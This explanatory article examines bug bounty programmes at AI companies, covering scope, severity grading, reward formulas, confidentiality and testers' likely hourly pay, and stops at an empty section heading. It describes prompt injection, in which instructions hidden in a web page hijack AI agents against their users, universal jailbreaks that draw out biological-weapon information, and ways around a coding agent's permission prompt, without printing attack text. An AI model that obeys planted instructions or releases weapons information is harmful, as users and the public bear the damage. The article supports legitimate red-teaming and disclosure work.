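# Bug Bounties for AI Systems: What Testers Are Paid and Whether It Matches Their Work

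## What a bug bounty is and what counts as a flaw in an AI system

A bug bounty is a standing offer by an organisation to pay outsiders who report flaws in its systems under published rules. Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Mozilla and Apple run bounties to catch security holes that their own engineers missed. AI companies run them too, mostly for the ordinary security of their websites and accounts and, more hesitantly, for the behaviour of their models. The outsiders call themselves hackers, bug hunters or security researchers, and "tester" here means any of them.

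Unlike a bounty, a vulnerability disclosure programme accepts reports of flaws but pays nothing for them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 40% ran a bounty and 16% ran an unpaid disclosure programme. Another 8% gave little more than a contact address, and 36% offered outsiders no way to report flaws. Only 18% mentioned AI-specific flaws in their policies.

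### From discovery to repair

Suppose a tester suspects that an AI company's website lets one customer open another customer's conversations. The tester first checks the scope, which is the list of products and kinds of flaw the company will pay for, and then starts probing, which may take an afternoon or several weeks. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, a study of Google's programme by Google researchers, point out that no contract, explicit or implicit, covers the tester's time. Pay is only loosely related to effort, because skill varies, luck matters, and nobody knows beforehand whether there is a bug to find. A tester who finds no bug earns nothing, and the company never learns how many hours the search took.

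If the suspicion proves right, the tester writes a report, usually with a proof of concept, which demonstrates that the flaw is real. OpenAI now pays a bonus for good reports. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI does so because a reliable proof of concept isolates the bug, shows when an attacker could exploit it and demonstrates the impact. A tester who writes a careful report therefore does part of the repair work that an engineer at the company would otherwise have to do.

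Next, the company triages incoming reports, which means checking and grading them. At Google, security engineers rate each report's quality and the flaw's severity and impact, then pass real issues to the teams that own the products. Wang and colleagues note that most reports give those teams nothing to fix. The company still pays an engineer to read these reports, and the testers who wrote them go unpaid.

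The engineers also look for duplicates, or reports of the same underlying problem. The first tester to report it gets the credit, and later testers normally get nothing, even if they did identical work. Testers can hardly guard against this because they do not see what others have submitted.

If a report passes the initial screening, the company decides how serious the flaw is. Google publishes a table of maximum rewards, but its reviewers set the actual sum, raising or lowering it for factors such as how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how well the tester described it. The company therefore judges the quality of what it is buying after the tester has already handed it over, and it pays the tester only after doing so. The company also pays for the repair, which may cost far more than the bounty or require only a one-line change.

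### Who takes part

Some testers hunt for bugs full time, others work at other companies or universities, and some are ordinary users who come across a flaw by accident. Google paid 632 people from 68 countries in 2023. Security firms also take part, partly because a striking find advertises their services. Three testers at one such firm, Hacktron AI, who go by rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob online, describe in *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) how they combined two critical vulnerabilities on 25 July 2026 to get into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and, from there, the company's internal code.

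Platforms act as intermediaries between testers and companies, and HackerOne and Bugcrowd are the most important ones for AI. A platform hosts a company's rules, takes in reports and handles payments. OpenAI runs its public bounties through Bugcrowd, and Anthropic uses HackerOne for its jailbreak bounty. Many AI bounties are private programmes, open only to testers the company has invited or accepted, often under a confidentiality agreement.

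### Three kinds of flaw

A security vulnerability lets someone get access, data or control they should not have. OpenAI (2025) uses the customary test of whether a flaw could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. The Hacktron find was of this kind. Although the victim was an AI company, the flaws were in ordinary software and account handling, and a bank or an airline could have had similar ones.

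Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the system act against its user. It matters most for agents, which are AI systems that browse, send messages or run code for a user, because a hijacked agent can leak the user's files or act in their name.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give output its safety rules forbid. The person typing it wants that output. It doesn't affect anyone else's account, and any harm comes later, when that person uses the output elsewhere. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which depend on the particular question, from universal ones, which defeat the safeguards across a wide range of questions.

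Companies accept a flaw more readily the more it resembles an ordinary security hole. Piao and colleagues counted what the 48 companies that mentioned AI flaws did with each kind:

| Kind of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
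| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small because most policies name only a few kinds of flaw, and the data end in 2025. Still, the gap between prompt injection and jailbreaks makes sense, because prompt injection, like a stolen password, harms someone other than the attacker. Google said it rejected jailbreaks because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session".

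### Why model behaviour fits the bounty badly

Besides the missing victim, each step that worked for the leaky website is harder when the flaw is in a model's behavior.

Triage depends on an engineer following the tester's steps and seeing the same result, but a language model given identical input may produce a forbidden answer on one attempt and refuse on the next. Piao and colleagues found that companies including Meta gave lack of reproducibility as a reason for exclusion. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reports on model output state how often the bad output appears. OpenAI requires a prompt injection to work at least half the time. If a tester succeeds on five attempts out of ten, the true rate could still be anywhere between about 19% and 81%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Estimating it to within ten percentage points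 takes roughly a hundred attempts, and the tester is not paid for making them.

Checking for duplicates depends on engineers being able to trace two reports to the same cause, but a jailbreak often can't be traced to a line of code. Adam Gleave, who heads the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager who has reported jailbreaks himself, cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. These could be counted as separate flaws or as many versions of a few weaknesses. A company that pays only for "novel" jailbreaks, as Anthropic does, has to choose between these counts, and its choice determines who gets paid.

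Grading a flaw's severity is harder still. Engineers can say fairly exactly what a stolen administrator account allows, but the harm from a paragraph of dangerous biology depends on how accurate it is, how much of it a reader could have found anyway, and what that reader already knows. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the answers are, and makes the judgement itself. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object that companies have a reason to grade low, because admitting a serious jailbreak embarrasses them, and that one company's top-severity finding may be rated minor at another. Both have a stake in how companies treat outside testers, and they do not show that any particular company has under-graded. But companies do have that incentive, and testers cannot check their grades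 when the rubric is secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome one partial remedy, a shared severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which Anthropic published in 2026 with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

A programmer can close a hole in a website, but blocking one jailbreak may leave similar ones working. Google has argued that fixing such issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, saying that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. If they are right, a jailbreak report is more useful as an example for training a defence than as notice of a single fault. Anthropic's terms are consistent with this view, since they let the company keep and use all submissions indefinitely for safety research and model development. Even after one company fixes a flaw, the same jailbreak may work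 on a competitor's model. For this reason, the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) classes universal jailbreaks as coordination problems rather than single-vendor bugs.

### How AI companies came to pay for it

People reported software flaws before companies paid for them on today's scale. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at the Software Engineering Institute in the United States has taken reports of vulnerabilities, coordinated fixes among the affected companies and then published advisories. Bug bounties added payment for such reports. By 2013 Google was paying bounties at rates it would leave largely unchanged for eleven years.

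OpenAI announced its bug bounty on 11 April 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). The bounty covered security vulnerabilities, and the company asked testers to report model safety issues through a separate form. OpenAI explained that safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*). The programme worked as a security bounty. By March 2026, OpenAI had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

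In August 2024 Anthropic invited selected testers to attack a safety system it had not yet released. It counted a jailbreak as universal if the jailbreak got the model to answer a defined number of specific harmful questions. The fixed list gave testers a clear target and made it easier for the company to judge whether they had succeeded. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* describes an earlier invite-only bounty that already rewarded reports of model safety issues, so Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) slightly overstated the novelty when it reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying people who found safety flaws in chatbot output.

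Governments took an interest once OpenAI and Anthropic were both running such schemes. On 2 September 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that tests advanced models, published *From bugs to bypasses* with the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI describes it as a study of how far cyber security methods can reduce the risks of generative AI. The two agencies proposed paid "safeguard bypass bounty programmes" alongside unpaid disclosure programmes. Rowe, in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, says the advice comes partly from AISI's experience judging a public contest to attack AI agents.

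Much of the advice concerns the burden on the company. Developers should define the scope clearly, deal with the weaknesses they can find themselves before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for instance with unique identifiers. They should also have sound basic security first, or they may mishandle the reports they receive. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* also reports the agencies' warning that triage could carry significant overheads and that a programme does not in itself make a model safer. The agencies left open what incentives testers need and how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where the model will be used.

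OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for problems that pose a real risk of abuse but don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability. The programme covers prompt injection against OpenAI's agents but not jailbreaks, which the company handles in private campaigns on particular dangers. Later in the year, OpenAI turned its campaign on biological risks into a permanent private programme. The company has thus partly moved away from its 2023 position. It now pays for reports about model behaviour where it can state a test for success, but testers must apply to take part in the most sensitive tests.

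As of August 2026, by Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both routes required a confidentiality agreement for jailbreaks involving biological and similar weapons. Under Anthropic's agreement, participants may not disclose a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it. This deprives testers of the public credit that ordinary bug hunters can often use to win clients or jobs. Anthropic's newer channel for cyberattack jailbreaks has no such agreement but pays nothing. Reports to other developers may get no substantive response. Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, with redacted evidence of chemical weapon instructions, and received only an automated reply.

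### Safe harbour

Probing someone else's computer system can break the law, and probing a model for forbidden output usually breaks its terms of use. Safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against testers who follow the rules. GitHub, for example, promises not to sue, press charges or notify the police over accidental or good-faith breaches of its bounty policy. Such a promise binds the company, but does not by itself bind prosecutors or the owner of another service that a test happens to touch.

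In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would stop bringing charges under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". A tester who gets a chatbot to give dangerous advice may not have found a security flaw in the legal sense. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. Piao and colleagues found safe harbour clauses in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of the rest, but a clause written for ordinary security testing may not cover a jailbreak.

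HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research on 20 January. It covers attempts to bypass a model's safety rules, and companies on the platform can adopt it separately from the one for conventional security. HackerOne also argues that a company should not decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith, or withdraw protection later because of a disagreement. Adoption is voluntary and does not change a programme's scope, so a company can promise not to sue over a jailbreak and still refuse to pay for it. Seven months later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still listed legal risk among the reasons testers might keep a jailbreak to themselves, because many companies exclude jailbreaks from the programmes their safe harbour covers.

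## How AI companies set rewards and what they pay

OpenAI and Google both base rewards on how severe the flaw is and how important the affected product is. These two judgements set a range or a maximum, within which a reviewer picks a sum. The company may add bonuses on top. Testers can read the published ranges before they start work, but they cannot know which range the reviewer will choose, and that choice determines most of the payment.

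### From a grade to a sum

OpenAI's security programme normally starts by grading a finding with Bugcrowd's Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy, a standard list that sorts common flaws from P1, the most serious, to P5, which earns nothing. Under the programme's 2024 rules, OpenAI could then change the grade for likelihood or impact "at OpenAI's sole discretion", but it promised a detailed explanation to any tester whose finding it downgraded. Rewards at the time normally ranged from $200 to $6,500, with a maximum of $20,000.

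Rewards depend partly on the product, because the same flaw does more damage in a service that more people rely on. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Google pays more for an AI flaw in Search than for the same flaw in NotebookLM, its research and note-taking tool. Google also ranks the types of flaw, with harmful actions by a hijacked AI system and leaks of sensitive data at the top. A tester who finds the highest-ranking type of flaw in a top-priority product can earn $20,000.

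Anthropic's security bounty likewise separates core products from the rest. Under rules dated 7 May 2026, Anthropic treats a feature in beta or research preview as non-core for the first month after its release. OpenAI now does roughly the opposite and pays more for flaws in recent features. One argument for Anthropic's policy is that a company's own engineers will probably find many of the flaws in a new feature anyway, so an outsider's report saves them less work. But customers and attackers are already using the feature, so an early report may prevent more harm, which supports OpenAI's policy.

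OpenAI's extra pay for recent features is part of a reform of its security bounty that it announced on 2 November 2026. The company wanted outsiders to look for vulnerabilities "that our testing may have missed", according to its announcement, carried by Targeted News Service. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI now pays a base reward of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product. Core products include ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the API Platform, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. The base reward for an exceptional critical flaw is up to $100,000. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical findings rose more than fourfold on average.

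OpenAI then multiplies the base by bonuses for the priority of the feature, the quality of the report and the tester's standing in a loyalty scheme. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives the calculation for the largest reward:

$100,000 × 1.30 (recent feature) × 1.15 (high-quality report) × 1.15 (top loyalty tier) = $171,925

The Italian site names the top tier, "31337" (hacker shorthand for "elite"), but not its multiplier, which the total implies is 1.15. Because the bonuses multiply one another, they add 72% to the base, rather than the 60% that adding them would give. The table applies the same multipliers to other cases, assuming that a newcomer gets no loyalty bonus.

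| Finding and tester | Base | Multipliers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptional flaw, recent feature, good report, top-tier tester | $100,000 | 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 | $171,925 |
| The same flaw and report from a newcomer | $100,000 | 1.30 × 1.15 | $149,500 |
| Critical flaw, recent feature, good report, top-tier tester | $30,000 | 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 | $51,578 |
| Critical flaw, older feature, good report, newcomer | $30,000 | 1.15 | $34,500 |
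| Critical flaw, older feature, ordinary report, newcomer | $30,000 | none | $30,000 |

The reviewer's grade affects the total much more than the bonuses do. All the bonuses together raise a reward by 72%, while raising the grade from critical to exceptional can more than triple the base. OpenAI first offered $100,000 in March 2025. Its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) reserved that sum for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings", but there is no obvious test for whether a finding is exceptional or differentiated.

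Under OpenAI's old reward ranges, a serious finding could earn far less than the maximum. Testers at Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a flaw that let them read private ChatGPT conversations, according to Punto Informatico, which considered the old rewards rather low compared with those of OpenAI's competitors. The site also gives reading users' messages as an example of an exceptional flaw, which could already earn up to $100,000, or 20 times as much. OpenAI may have had good reason to rate the flaw lower, for instance if an attacker could reach only some conversations, and its reviewers don't have to follow a news site's example.

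The 15% quality bonus encourages testers most on critical flaws, where they need it least. They already have strong reasons to document these flaws well, since a reviewer who cannot follow the report may downgrade it. The bonus is worth $4,500 on a $30,000 finding, which easily justifies an extra day on the proof of concept, but only $75 on a $500 finding.

Because of the loyalty bonus, OpenAI can pay two testers different amounts for the same work. Presumably it hopes testers who already know its products will keep coming back and send fewer worthless reports than newcomers. Pogorelec also mentions short campaigns, with separate bonus pools, for testers who try newly launched features. OpenAI had run similar promotions since March 2025.

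The company applied the new ranges to reports it had received but not yet paid for. It also promised to pay the difference on bounties awarded in the 30 days before the announcement, but a tester whose bounty was awarded in September gets no top-up. Under Anthropic's security rules, by contrast, a flaw stays under the policy in force when the tester reported it, so later cuts or increases don't affect testers who are waiting to be paid.

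Other Anthropic rules affect whether a report earns a reward at all. If one underlying fault produces several vulnerabilities, Anthropic pays a single bounty for all of them. A report may earn $100 if it leads Anthropic only to describe a risk in its documentation, or if it leads another company to make the fix. In May 2026 Anthropic was rebuilding the part of Claude Code, its coding agent, that asks the user for permission before running commands. It still welcomed reports of ways around that prompt but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates if the rebuild was going to fix them. A tester could therefore be the first outsider to find a real flaw and still go unpaid because of a planned fix whose details outsiders can't see.

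### How jailbreak bounties pay for partial success

A jailbreak may succeed only partly. For example, it may get a model to answer three out of ten forbidden questions, or all ten too vaguely to be useful. Companies that pay for jailbreaks therefore need a rule for partial success, which a table of severity grades does not provide.

Anthropic shares a set of harmful biological questions with the testers it accepts and pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak. Payment follows a sliding scale, with the top amount for jailbreaks that produce answers containing highly specific harmful information. Under earlier rules, Anthropic scaled the payment by the number of target questions a jailbreak got the model to answer, with a multiplier of 1.05 for each especially detailed answer. It later shifted money towards universal jailbreaks, so a method that worked on only a few questions became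 worth less by comparison.

That shift makes sense for the company because someone trying to build a biological weapon would need help with a long series of problems, and a jailbreak that gets one answer leaves most of them unsolved. Narrow jailbreaks are also easier to find, so a company that paid well for them would end up buying many. The shift makes testers' income less certain, because more of the money depends on finding a jailbreak that works on the whole series.

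OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, offered $25,000 for the first jailbreak that got the model to answer all five of the program's biology questions. The tester had to use a single prompt in a fresh conversation, without triggering the company's moderation. OpenAI could choose to pay smaller awards for partial success.

If a tester's method works on any one question 80% of the time, and each result is independent of the others, the chance of clearing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 90% per question the chance is 59%, and at 50% it is 3%. If the company paid in proportion to questions answered, the tester with the 80% method would earn 80% of the prize on average. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the average falls to about a third. Real questions are probably not independent, since a prompt that gets past a safeguard once is likely to do so again on a similar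 question, and a tester may be able to try more than once. Both would raise the odds. But a method that is nearly good enough still earns much less under OpenAI's rule than under a proportional one, unless the company chooses to pay more than the rule requires.

OpenAI's April terms guaranteed a reward only for the first universal jailbreak, so a tester who came second with an entirely different method might get nothing, even though the company would presumably want to know about both. Anthropic pays for each novel universal jailbreak, so both testers could earn a reward. When OpenAI (2026) made the contest permanent in July, it doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 and kept partial awards discretionary. Testing on GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July, and the programme moved on to GPT-5.6.

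Anthropic also gives its testers free access to a copy of its latest model with the current safeguards attached, which they may use only for authorised attacks. OpenAI requires applicants to already have a ChatGPT account.

### Posted maxima

The table gives the largest rewards that AI companies have advertised, with the date of each figure.

| Programme | Earlier maxima | Latest maximum |
|---|---|---|
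| OpenAI, security | $20,000 (April 2023), $100,000 (March 2025) | $100,000 base, about $172,000 with bonuses (November 2026) |
| OpenAI, safety | none | $7,500 (March 2026) |
| OpenAI, biology jailbreaks, private | $25,000 (April 2026) | $50,000 (July 2026) |
| Anthropic, universal jailbreaks, private | $15,000 (August 2024), $25,000 (May 2025) | $35,000 (mid-2026) |
| Google, flaws in AI products | none | $20,000 (mid-2026) |

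Quinn notes in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that Microsoft has also extended its bounties to AI and to third-party code that affects its cloud services.

Anthropic's maximum reward more than doubled in under two years, while the scope of its bounties narrowed. In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas, including cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a 2025 round that offered up to $25,000, covered only those weapons and stayed open for about a week. The current programme concentrates on biological threats. Anthropic has since opened a channel for universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, but it offers no reward for them, compared with up to $15,000 in 2024.

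The task has probably become harder as well. The 2025 testers faced an updated version of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system for blocking jailbreaks, which uses a written list of principles about forbidden content. If each new version takes more work to defeat, a tester could earn less per hour under the $35,000 maximum than an earlier tester did under the $15,000 one.

OpenAI's maximum rewards can differ widely for flaws that do the same harm. An attacker could steal a user's files through a fault in ordinary account security or by hijacking the user's AI agent. In March 2026, when OpenAI opened a safety programme with a maximum reward of $7,500, its security programme offered up to $100,000. The November reform raised only the security rewards. OpenAI says its teams may move a report between the programmes, depending on scope and on which team is responsible. For a severe flaw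 that could fit either programme, that decision could affect the tester's reward more than any of the November bonuses.

Some difference between the two ceilings is defensible if rewards reflect the value of the fix. Engineers can usually close a hole in account security for good, while a prompt injection may come back in another form, so the company gets a less durable repair for its money. But if the reward is supposed to reflect the harm an attacker could do, a gap of thirteen to one is hard to justify. Google puts hijacked AI systems at the top of its AI scale and offers up to $20,000 for them, nearly three times OpenAI's safety maximum.

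### What testers actually receive

Average rewards are far smaller than the maximums. Only OpenAI's programmes have a series of published averages, which come from figures on Bugcrowd and press reports.

| OpenAI programme and period | Flaws rewarded | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Security, first day, April 2023 | 14 | $1,287.50 |
| Security, launch to mid-June 2023 | 50 | about $786 |
| Security, three months to late March 2026 | 417 since launch | $590.95 |
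| Safety, first days, March 2026 | 2 | $500 |
| Safety, three months to mid-2026 | 6 since launch | $250 |

The first average, from Pringle's (2023) *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’*, covers 14 flaws that earned about $18,000 in total, less than the $20,000 OpenAI was then advertising for a single exceptional discovery. The next comes from The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. Together, the two averages imply that the next 36 flaws earned about $591 each. In early 2026, Quinn found nearly the same average on the programme's page.

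The match is a coincidence, since the mix of flaws must have changed in three years, but it does show that a maximum is a poor guide to ordinary pay. OpenAI had raised its security maximum fivefold in between, and in early 2026 the maximum was about 170 times the average. A company that raises its maximum promises more for a kind of flaw that testers almost never find, and it pays nothing extra until someone finds one.

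OpenAI had rewarded 209 submissions by March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025), and it rewarded about as many again in the following year. The higher maximum may not have caused this growth, because OpenAI also launched many products that year, which gave testers more to attack.

A company can have a low average reward without underpaying, because most rewards should be small if most accepted reports concern minor flaws. The averages also leave out everyone who found nothing. By mid-June 2023, more than 4,500 people had signed up for OpenAI's programme, and the company had accepted 50 vulnerabilities. The Record found that OpenAI's maximum reward at the time was similar to those of two other Bugcrowd customers, Okta and Netflix, but lower than those of Tesla and Sophos, which also used Bugcrowd.

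Google has published less, but its figures give some indication of report quality. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) lists over 140 reports and more than $50,000 in payments, or roughly $360 per report, in about the first year of rewards for flaws in generative AI. About one report in six led a product team to make a change. If Google paid only for those reports, the average reward was a little over $2,000, though it may well have paid for others. Brown and Jaycox add that the one-in-six rate resembled the rate across Google's whole bounty programme, which suggests that AI reports in that first year were no less useful than others.

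OpenAI's averages all predate the November 2026 reform. If the mix of findings stayed the same and every security reward rose fourfold, the average would now be about $2,400, but this estimate is rough at best. OpenAI's fourfold figure applies to the midpoints of reward ranges and excludes low-severity findings. Including those findings would lower the estimate, while including the new bonuses would raise it. Higher pay may also change the mix of reports.

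### Six rewards from the safety programme

The $250 average has attracted the most criticism. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reports that OpenAI had rewarded only six vulnerabilities although the safety programme had begun in July 2025. The post gives no source for that date, and OpenAI announced on 25 March 2026 that it was launching the public programme "today". Quinn, writing a few days later, found two rewards on Bugcrowd's page. OpenAI had earlier run private campaigns on biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, so a private version of the programme may have existed in 2025, but the public one began in March 2026.

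The correction raises the rate from one reward every two months (six in a year) to about two a month (six in about three months). This is still slow compared with the security programme, which rewarded 14 flaws within a day of opening.

The sums are small on either date. The programme's minimum reward is $250, so an average of $250 means that every reward in those three months was the minimum. The first two rewards, which averaged $500, must have dropped out of the three-month window by then. If the other four were $250 each, OpenAI had paid about $2,000 in total through its public programme for agent safety.

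The post's author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but also suggests that too few people may know about the programme, or that OpenAI may be defining acceptable reports narrowly to save money. The last explanation seems weak, because even a hundred rewards at the $7,500 maximum would total $750,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. It is more plausible that OpenAI wants to save staff time, since a strict rule about what counts leaves engineers with fewer reports to examine.

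### The 50% rule

The forum post calls OpenAI's requirement that a prompt injection work at least half the time "far too high of a burden", since a flaw that works only occasionally can still do great damage.

This is correct as a point about harm. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and they hijack one in ten visiting agents. If a thousand agents read the page, about a hundred will act against their users, and the attacker loses almost nothing from the nine hundred failures.

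OpenAI gives no detailed reason for the 50% cut-off, but one may be that reliable flaws are easier to triage. An engineer needs only four attempts to have a better than 90% chance of reproducing a flaw that works half the time, but 22 for a flaw that works one time in ten. It is also harder to check the repair of a less reliable flaw. If the repair had not worked, the flaw that works half the time would have only about a 3% chance of failing five times in a row, while the less reliable flaw would have to fail 29 times in a row to get the chance below 5%. Still, a company that owns the model can automate these attempts cheaply, so this is a better reason to ask testers to measure the success rate than to set a cut-off at 50%.

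The rule is also narrower than the criticism implies, because OpenAI's announcement applies the 50% figure only to prompt injections and the data leaks they cause. The detailed rules, quoted in the forum post, call for "consistently reproducible" issues but also allow partial or probabilistic attacks with a high impact if the tester can show the result was not a fluke. According to the post, a terrorist group would need a jailbreak to work only once, but OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from this programme and tests biological ones separately, by whether they get its five questions answered.

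The announcement and the detailed rules conflict. A tester with a dangerous injection that works 20% of the time may conclude from the announcement that reporting it is pointless, and from the rules that it might earn $7,500. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* adds that the top reward requires a clear set of recommended steps or mitigations, and that OpenAI decides the amounts. Testers would learn more from a published reward for each combination of success rate and impact than they do from a single threshold.

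### The exclusion of ordinary jailbreaks

OpenAI's safety programme, Anthropic's security bounty and Google's AI bounty all exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI's announcement gives as examples jailbreaks that make a model use rude language or repeat what anyone could find with a search engine. Few people would argue that a company should pay for those, since many users already make chatbots misbehave for fun and post the results, and paying for each example would overwhelm the engineers with reports.

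*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that every leading developer should pay for jailbreaks that release dangerous information, at least when they give substantial help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the post, OpenAI's rules exclude disallowed content because such problems are "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". But OpenAI pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology, which is no easier to fix by traditional means. It can do this because it wrote five questions that define success. Anthropic's 2024 round also covered cybersecurity and chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, so companies can evidently run such tests outside biology. The difficulty of fixing jailbreaks therefore cannot be the whole reason for leaving those areas out.

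A better reason is cost, because experts have to write each set of questions and judge whether the answers would really help anyone. This takes more knowledge than checking whether a stolen password works. The post suggests that a language model could do the first round of grading. That would reduce the cost, but a company would still want an expert to check any answer before paying $35,000 for it.

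The post's wider proposal is that companies pay for almost any flaw that could cause substantial harm and can't reasonably be blamed on simple user error. This would be harder to put into practice, because reviewers would have to decide who was to blame in each case as well as how bad the harm was, and testers would find the outcome even harder to predict than it is now. OpenAI already has a narrower provision of this kind. It may pay for a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and the company can take specific steps to fix it.

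### Confidentiality and admission

OpenAI and Anthropic have strong reasons for keeping secret some of what their confidentiality agreements cover. If a tester published Anthropic's question set, others could tailor jailbreaks to those questions, and success on them would no longer show that a jailbreak was universal. A working jailbreak for biological weapons is also dangerous to disclose until the company has blocked it.

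Other parts of the agreement are harder to defend on those grounds. Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that it exists and that they belong to it, but Anthropic forbids them to disclose anything else about it without permission. On its face, the ban covers what they earned and how the company graded their work, neither of which would help anyone build a weapon. As a result, testers cannot compare grades with one another or warn newcomers if the grading is stingy.

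Anthropic requires less secrecy in its security bounty, where it says it fully supports testers' right to publish what they find and asks only to coordinate the timing. It is probably stricter about jailbreaks because they stay dangerous for longer. A description of a website flaw is of little use to attackers once engineers have fixed it, while an old jailbreak may still work on another company's model or inspire a new one. This is a reason to keep methods secret, but it doesn't apply to what testers are paid.

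For its GPT-5.5 contest, OpenAI invited people with experience in security, biosecurity or attacking AI systems, and Anthropic also looks for relevant experience. This reduces weak reports and the risk of giving hazardous questions to the wrong person. But it excludes capable people who have no record yet, and it is hard to build one when the best-paid programmes are closed and forbid participants to show their work. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* proposes a practice environment without sensitive information, where applicants could show their skills and explain their approach. The company would have to build and staff it, but could then choose testers by skill.

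### Unpublished decisions

OpenAI should give testers an explanation when it downgrades their reports, at least under the 2024 security rules, but other testers learn nothing from it. The companies do not publish a list of accepted and rejected safety reports with reasons, so newcomers have to guess what reviewers will value and may spend weeks on work that earns nothing.

The forum post asks for real examples of both kinds, with the sums paid and without details that would help an attacker. The companies have reason to be cautious, because even a short description can point to a weakness that is still partly open. This reason often doesn't apply to rejected reports. If OpenAI rejected a report because the behaviour was harmless, describing that behaviour can hardly be dangerous.

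Publishing totals would be even safer. Brown and Jaycox published the number of reports Google had received, the share that led to changes and the amount it had paid, without revealing any flaws. Outsiders know that OpenAI's safety programme paid for six reports, but not how many it received. If it received ten, testers have mostly ignored the programme, and better publicity or higher pay might help. If it received a thousand, either most were worthless or the rules exclude nearly everything testers find.

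## Pay per hour of skilled work

A $35,000 reward is excellent pay for a week's work and poor pay for a year's. Comparing a bounty with a wage takes three numbers:

expected hourly pay = chance of an accepted, first-reported finding × reward ÷ hours spent

Suppose a tester spends 30 hours looking for flaws in a company's website. The chance of finding one that the company will accept is 40%, and the chance that nobody else has already reported it is 75%. The chance of earning the reward is then 0.40 × 0.75, or 30%. If the reward is $1,000, expected hourly pay is 0.30 × $1,000 ÷ 30, or $10. The tester will earn either $1,000 or nothing, so the $10 is an average over many such searches.

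The tester can't know any of these numbers beforehand. The chance of finding a flaw depends on how many remain after the company's engineers and earlier testers have looked, which outsiders can't see. The flaws that are quickest to find are also the most likely to have already been reported. The company sets the reward only after it receives the report. The hours have no upper limit, and they include writing the report, answering engineers' questions and sometimes disputing the grade.

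Companies rarely know how much their rewards pay per hour. But Anthropic estimated how many hours outsiders had spent trying to break its safeguards, and published the results to show how hard they had tried.

### Anthropic's 2024 programme

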